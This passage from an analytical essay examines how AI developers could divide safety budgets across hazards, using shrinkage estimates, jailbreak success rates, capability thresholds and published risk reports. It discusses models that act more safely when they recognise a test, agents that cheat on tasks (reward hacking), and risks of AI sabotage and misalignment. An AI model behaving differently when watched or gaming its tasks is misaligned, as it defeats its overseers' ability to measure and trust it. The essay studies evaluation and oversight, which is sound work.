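where m is the number of variants per request and r is the correlation between results for variants of the same request. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of attacks built from templates, several harm subcategories started from fewer than ten requests, each expanded into roughly 600 prompts. Physical harm had six. If r is 0.1 (an assumption, since the study doesn't report it), those 3,600 prompts are worth about 59 independent ones. A developer who used the full count would make the standard error almost eight times too small, and so would hardly shrink one of the least certain estimates.

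### Are the errors independent?

Measuring the correlation between errors takes repeated tests of the same model by different teams and judges, but published studies mostly compare different models under one set of tests.

Pal's study, for example, gave each model 80 prompts in each of five categories (cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons), so the margin of error is up to ±11 percentage points per category. Correlations between the models' profiles across the five categories were as high as 0.97, but with only five points per model, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.99.

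Even a precise correlation between two models' rates would not tell a developer how the errors in those rates are related. A high correlation means that the same hazards have high rates in both models. The models may really be weaker on those hazards, for instance if safety training covers weapons better than fraud, or the shared prompts and judge may make some categories look worse than they are. Correlating categories across models doesn't separate these causes either. In six models for which Pal lists both rates, the cybercrime and weapons rates have a correlation of about 0.95, largely because models with weak safeguards are weak in both.

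Other comparisons have the same limit, but they show that one overall level of safety can't explain all the results. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, models kept largely the same ranking across five types of attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three models across ten harm categories and found larger reversals in ranking. In the cybersecurity category, attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 0.28% and 1.17% against the two Fable models, but Claude Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three in several other categories.

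Without a direct measurement, a developer has to reason from the likely causes of shared error.

**Attacks.** If one team uses the same few techniques everywhere, the team's strengths and weaknesses affect every estimate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) shows how much the choice of attacks can matter. With plain requests, the rate of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content, a ratio of 13 to 1. When the testers applied the same set of jailbreaks to every hazard, all the rates fell between 14.78% and 22.66%, and the largest ratio was about 1.5 to 1. A developer who spent in proportion to the first set of rates would divide the budget very unequally, while using the second set would give a nearly equal split. Both sets may be accurate, the first for users who make plain requests and the second for users who try jailbreaks.

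Under stronger attacks, the odds of an unsafe response rose at least elevenfold for violent crimes but fell slightly for sexual content. The shared-error model from the earlier calculations shifts every category by the same amount, so it is too simple to describe the effect of attacks.

**Judges.** The MLCommons testers had to leave one attack out of their results after finding a limitation in their evaluator that would have affected every hazard they had tested with that attack.

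**Models that recognise tests.** A model might behave more safely when it infers that someone is testing it. Hazards whose tests look more artificial would then appear safer. Suppose a model would help with 10% of fraud requests and 10% of biology requests in real use, but refuses whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 30% of the fraud tests and 90% of the biology tests, the measured rates are 7% for fraud and 1% for biology. Kaur points out that if the model makes a single decision about whether it is being tested, and that decision governs all its answers, extra prompts add little information.

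Adding prompts makes the remaining errors more correlated across categories, because it reduces sampling error but not shared error. If both errors are 3 points in each category, the correlation between two categories' errors is 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5. With four times as many prompts, the sampling error falls to 1.5 points and the correlation rises to 9/(9 + 2.25) = 0.8. A developer that can run many automated attacks will therefore have estimates that look precise but whose remaining errors are mostly shared. Ordinary empirical Bayes shrinks such estimates by the wrong amount.

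### Whether the rates share a scale

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on 78 AI models, lists results by risk area. Two of its reports from November 2026 include these rates:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that an attacker gets past the model's safeguards in one attempt. The third gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. An attacker with a 2.9% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Cheating in 0.8% of runs could mean thousands of incidents a day or almost none, depending on how many people use the agent. There is no reason to pull any of GPT-6.2 Astra's three rates toward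 their average of 1.7%.

The earlier advice to shrink rates first and then multiply by severity therefore works only within groups of tests that count the same kind of event. Chemical and biological misuse could form such a group, but two categories are too few to estimate a prior. A developer could instead learn a prior for each hazard from other models, since Gray Swan has run each of its two misuse tests on 54 models. This solves the problem of scale, but the prior then describes a typical model and may fit poorly for a developer with unusually good or bad safeguards. Gray Swan also takes its attacks from public competitions, so a technique that participants overlook could be missing from several benchmarks at once.

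Two successful attacks can differ in severity even when they are counted in the same unit. In a post about safeguards against cyberattacks, Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Within one study, Wan and colleagues' annotator counted instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful whether or not they would work, but counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly cause harm.

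The rates also reflect past spending. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, models have become harder to jailbreak mainly because companies invested in safeguards, rather than because the models became smarter. A low rate for biological misuse may therefore reflect earlier investment rather than the benefit of spending more.

### Hierarchical models already in use

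A hierarchical model estimates several related quantities together and learns from the data how similar they are. Empirical Bayes does this for a list of hazards. Researchers already use hierarchical models in AI risk studies, but for narrower purposes than comparing hazards.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The estimate is that AI multiplied the chance of success by 0.79, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

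People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a model that pulls the tasks' results toward each other. It also includes a term for each participant's skill, because a skilled person tends to succeed at several tasks. For the core tasks, the estimated ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a new task of the same type, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

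Pooling turned a slight apparent harm into a slight apparent benefit, although neither result is statistically clear. Pooling was reasonable here because the tasks belonged to one workflow, had the same participants, and all ended in success or failure. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, but they compared several models and got similar pooled estimates. This example does not support pulling an estimate for biology toward one for fraud.

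Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, used a hierarchical model to handle shared error. Eighteen people rated the responses of four AI models to 363 attack scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish, for a total of 52,272 ratings. The statistical model has a separate term for each scenario and each rater, so a harsh rater doesn't make an AI model look more dangerous. The statistical model also gives each of the three harm categories its own effect, without pulling the categories toward a common mean. The most vulnerable AI model was Pixtral Large in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish.

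A developer could extend this design to its hazards by modelling the log-odds of a successful attack as

overall level + category + prompt + judge + (judge × category).

The category terms would come from a common prior, which produces the shrinkage. The last term captures errors such as one judge's tendency to miss misinformation in particular. With only one judge, the developer can't separate that term from the category's true risk, no matter how many prompts it uses. Separating them requires at least two judges to score some of the same responses, and a mistake that both make will still look like real risk. The same applies to attack teams.

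### Which errors shrinkage reduces

Suppose the true values and the sampling errors both have a variance of 9, and a lenient judge adds 3 to every estimate. A raw estimate then has an expected squared error of 18, with 9 from sampling and 9 from the judge. With many categories, shrinkage toward the average cuts the sampling part to 4.5 but leaves the judge's part at 9, because the average is also 3 too high. The total falls to 13.5. The developer would calculate a standard error of 2.1 for the posterior mean, but the typical error is 3.7.

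Shrinkage also can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. The AI models in Hong and colleagues' trial did well on biology benchmarks but didn't significantly increase the number of novices who completed the work. Those models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about what current ones can do. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attackers may write prompts much closer to the tests, but without evidence of that, a test with no failures doesn't put an upper bound on the harm rate in actual use.

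| Source of error | Does shrinkage reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Too few prompts | Yes | More independent prompts |
| Many variants of a few requests | Yes, if the standard error allows for them | More distinct requests |
| A judge's mistakes in one category | Only if the noise variance includes them | Human labels in that category |
| A bias shared by all categories | No | Human labels, or a second team and judge |
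| A model that recognises tests | No | More realistic tests |
| Rates that count different events | No, and it can add error | Separate priors, or conversion to a common unit |
| A test that doesn't predict real harm | No | Trials with people, and data on real incidents |

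## How AI developers decide what to spend on each hazard

No AI developer is known to have published a safety budget divided by either the plug-in rule or the posterior-mean rule. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to advanced AI, reports that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger security and tighter controls on its use. Under this approach, the cost depends on the safeguards each threshold requires.

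### Thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a table that matches safeguards to four thresholds, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A model crosses the first threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic then plans to maintain filters on requests, vetting for users exempt from the filters, continual red-teaming, and security against theft of the model. The table doesn't list spending amounts. An officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" for the policy.

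The policy covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its usage rules and other research, so the policy does not cover how to divide money between hazards such as fraud and election integrity.

Thresholds can also change the size of the budget, which both allocation rules take as given. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development in August 2026, after the model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

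### Noise near a threshold

Suppose that full safeguards for a hazard cost $10 million a year, that monitoring alone costs $1 million, and that the threshold is 10 on a danger scale. Hazards with estimates of 9.9, 10.1 and 30 then get $1 million, $10 million and $10 million. If the developer split the same $21 million in proportion to the estimates, the hazards would get $4.2 million, $4.2 million and $12.6 million. The threshold rule gives the second hazard ten times as much as the first, which has nearly the same estimate, and the same amount as the third, which has an estimate about three times as high.

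Noise therefore matters only when the true value is close to the threshold. With normal errors, the probability that an estimate falls on the wrong side is

Φ(−distance from the threshold / standard error),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Distance from the threshold, in standard errors | Probability of the wrong decision |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

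An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* accepted lighter safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for stricter ones. A developer could define that distance in standard errors, so poorly tested hazards would need a wider margin.

Shrinkage changes a threshold decision only if the threshold lies between the raw estimate and the posterior mean. In the earlier fraud example, the estimate was 12 and the posterior mean was 9. With a threshold of 10, a developer would apply full safeguards based on the raw estimate but not based on the posterior mean. With a threshold of 5 or 15, both lead to the same decision.

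The posterior mean is enough for this decision if the benefit of the safeguards is proportional to the true value and the threshold is the point where that benefit equals their cost. It isn't enough if every missed crossing is equally bad. If missing a crossing is nine times as bad as installing unnecessary safeguards, the developer should install them whenever the probability of a crossing exceeds 10%. Suppose the threshold is 10 and two hazards each have a posterior mean of 8. The probability of a crossing is 2% for the hazard with a posterior standard deviation of 1, and 25% for the one with a posterior standard deviation of 3. Only the second hazard needs the safeguards, but a planner following Moon's rule would treat the two alike.

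Automated AI research provides a real case of doubt near a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low. But after access to extensive non-public data, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a disagreement would matter little under a proportional rule, since both sides considered the risk low, but under a threshold rule it could determine whether the developer needs a whole set of safeguards.

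### Risk ratings in words

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and requires each one to cover the threats, the test evidence, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the remaining risk. It does not require the reports to include standard errors or spending by hazard. Its system cards do give margins of error for some test results, such as the pooled rate for Claude Opus 4.1.

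Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February summarised four threats as follows:

| Threat | Overall risk | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible | Internal monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals |
| Automated research | Very low | Monitoring of research ability, checks for dangerous goals |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Real-time filters, bug bounties, vetting of exempt users, protection against theft |
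| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Monitoring of capabilities |

A developer can't divide money in proportion to ratings like "very low" and "low". Replacing the ratings with numbers wouldn't be enough, because the numbers, like attack success rates, would reflect past spending on safeguards. In the table, known weapons have the most extensive safeguards and a lower rating than novel weapons, so a developer who spent in proportion to remaining risk might cut the filters for known weapons because they had worked.

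A footnote in the February report contains something like a severity weight. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage by AI models raised the probability of one of the other catastrophes by 50%, the expected harm of the sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. A developer could use ratios like this to put different hazards on one scale.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a more formal argument about misalignment, built from eight claims with verbal likelihoods such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic breaks each part of the risk down into

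probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated.

Either rule could use this structure if the factors had numbers and error ranges, but the errors would be large. Suppose the developer's best guess for each factor could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If the three errors are independent, the product could easily be off by a factor of 3.3. Its expected value would also be about twice the product of the three best guesses, because overestimates and underestimates by the same factor don't cancel in an average. A developer who multiplied the best guesses would therefore understate the hazard by about half before any shrinkage.

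The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to Mowshowitz, the claims implied a very low risk, and Anthropic chose the higher rating because uncertainty had increased. Shrinkage would also raise a low but uncertain estimate toward the average, but the posterior-mean rule would give the size of the increase, which a change from "very low" to "low" does not.

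Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for outsiders to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more of the underlying evidence before anyone tries to verify the conclusions. That would also help with budgets, since applying an allocation rule requires the evidence behind a rating more than the rating itself.

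METR's (2026) original review of the February report found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August rating in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

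They called their review "relatively lightweight", and it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Still, their explanation for the low risk matters for a budget. If a hazard is small because models are not yet capable enough, its current size is weak evidence of what safety spending achieves, and any estimate of it will go out of date as models improve.

### Is there a fixed budget to divide?

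Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* discusses when "safety budget" is a useful concept. The budget is the amount of usefulness a developer will give up for safety, so it can include slower development as well as money. The concept works well for a developer who cares about the risks but is under pressure to keep up with competitors, and so picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness given up. It also works for a developer who cares less but lets safety-minded staff choose the measures within a fixed budget.

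The concept of a fixed safety budget works badly when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A company trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed employees may not choose the measures that prevent the most harm. Laws may also prescribe particular measures. A legal limit on total risk would let the company find the cheapest way to meet it, but Redwood Research considers an effective limit of this kind implausible.

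In the earlier six-category example, category A should get 11% of the budget. If a law requires the developer to spend 30% on it, the developer does best to divide the other 70% among the other categories in proportion to their posterior means. With logarithmic returns, this still wastes about 9% of the budget, nearly as much as the plug-in rule did. A developer under strong outside pressure may therefore gain more by persuading a regulator to change one requirement than by improving its statistics. A requirement wastes no money if the developer would have spent at least that much anyway.

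Even a developer who is free to choose has to set the total safety budget first. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this decision for computing power. It starts with a company that uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. More safety research must therefore take computing power from customers or from the development of stronger models. A regulator wants to minimise the probability that humans lose control of AI, while limiting both the service that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities.

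Safety research can take computing power from customers or from development. Which causes the smaller loss depends on how much customers gain when development is complete. In Gan's main scenario, taking it from customers causes the smaller loss if they will get more than 63.5% of computing power afterwards, because they then lose a lot if completion is delayed. Below that share, taking it from development causes the smaller loss. In a scenario where the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%, safety research that uses computing power taken from customers and is concentrated in the early months reduces it to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these as results of assumed risk levels, not as forecasts.

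The model has only one catastrophe, so developers can't use it to divide safety spending among hazards. But it shows why errors that don't change how the budget is divided can still matter. A developer who overestimates every net benefit by 50% and sets the total budget in proportion to the estimates will spend 50% too much.

In Gan's model, early safety research is worth more than later research because the knowledge it builds reduces the danger in every later month. A developer comparing such research with a fraud filter should count the research's benefits in later years, or it will spend too little on preventing loss of control.

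Gan also mentions two public spending targets. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024, a group of researchers called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The pledge covers one hazard and the proposal sets only an overall amount, so neither gives a way to compare hazards.

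### Expert opinion as a prior

A developer with ten categories has little data to learn a prior from, and an outside survey could help. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. For each risk, the experts estimated the probabilities of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

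The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations continued their current practices. The risks with the most severe expected harm were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the experts' average estimates were still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

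These probabilities are probably not independent. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The experts may be that pessimistic, but more likely the categories overlap and many answers describe the same disasters.

The survey also covers AI in society as a whole, so it doesn't measure a developer's net benefit. A filter, for example, can do little about competition between companies. The survey puts cyberattacks and biological weapons in one category, although a developer tests and funds them separately. The top of its scale groups disasters that kill one million people with those that kill a hundred million, which is too coarse for severity weights. The difference between the two scenarios is more useful than either one alone, because it shows how much the experts think safeguards would reduce each risk. If safeguards would lower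 one risk from 20% to 15% and another from 15% to 5%, the second might deserve more money despite being smaller, depending on the cost.

A developer shouldn't be too confident in the averages just because they come from 272 experts. Experts read the same research, and in a Delphi survey they also see each other's views. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3 (an assumption), the earlier formula for effective sample size gives 272/(1 + 271 × 0.3), or about 3.3 independent opinions. When asked separately which industries are vulnerable, the experts agreed more about the most and least vulnerable industries than about those in between. If the same holds for hazards, the survey could help a developer set a higher prior mean for a few hazards and a lower one for a few others, but not rank the rest. The prior variance should stay large enough for the developer's own test results to override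 the prior.

### What a developer would have to record

To use the posterior-mean rule, a developer would need the following for each category:

- an estimate of what more spending would achieve, with a standard error that includes guesses about attack frequency and damage
- the covariance of its error with the errors in other categories
- its expected severity, recorded separately from the test results so that the developer can shrink the rates first
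- past spending, and how much harm it prevented

The covariance is probably the hardest to estimate. Two teams with separate judges can estimate it by testing the same model. In each category, the developer subtracts one team's estimate from the other's, which cancels the true value and leaves the difference between their errors. If the teams are independent and their errors follow the same distribution, the product of the differences for two categories is on average twice the covariance. For example, if the first team's estimate is higher by 4 for fraud and by 3 for cyberattack, the product is 12 and the estimated covariance is 6.

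One such product is an extremely rough estimate, and ten categories have 45 pairs. The developer could assume that all pairs have the same covariance, then average the products over the pairs, several models and, ideally, several teams. This method would miss mistakes that all teams share, because they cancel along with the true values.

The developer should also record how it tested each category. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated red-teaming system for its biological weapons filters in October 2026, meeting its goal of matching or exceeding everything its bug bounty participants could find together. If a developer improved its attacks in only one category, that category could seem more dangerous than before even though only the test had changed.

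Past spending helps to estimate the value of future spending. With logarithmic returns, raising the spending on a category from b₁ to b₂ reduces harm by θ · ln(b₂/b₁), so

θ = reduction in yearly harm / ln(b₂/b₁).

Suppose a developer doubled its spending on fraud from $2 million to $4 million, and the estimated yearly harm fell from $26 million to $19 million. Then θ, the quantity the allocation rules use, is 7/0.69, or about 10, and the next dollar would avert about $2.50 of harm. This estimate of θ is noisy. If each harm figure has an independent standard error of $2 million, the estimate has a standard error of about 4.

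Comparing two years has the same weakness as the before-and-after studies of road repairs, so it is better to test the same model with and without the safeguard.

The developer must also check that the safeguard runs in actual use. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats over eleven months. A test with the filters on would have overstated the protection in those chats, and a budget record would have shown only that Anthropic had paid for the filters.
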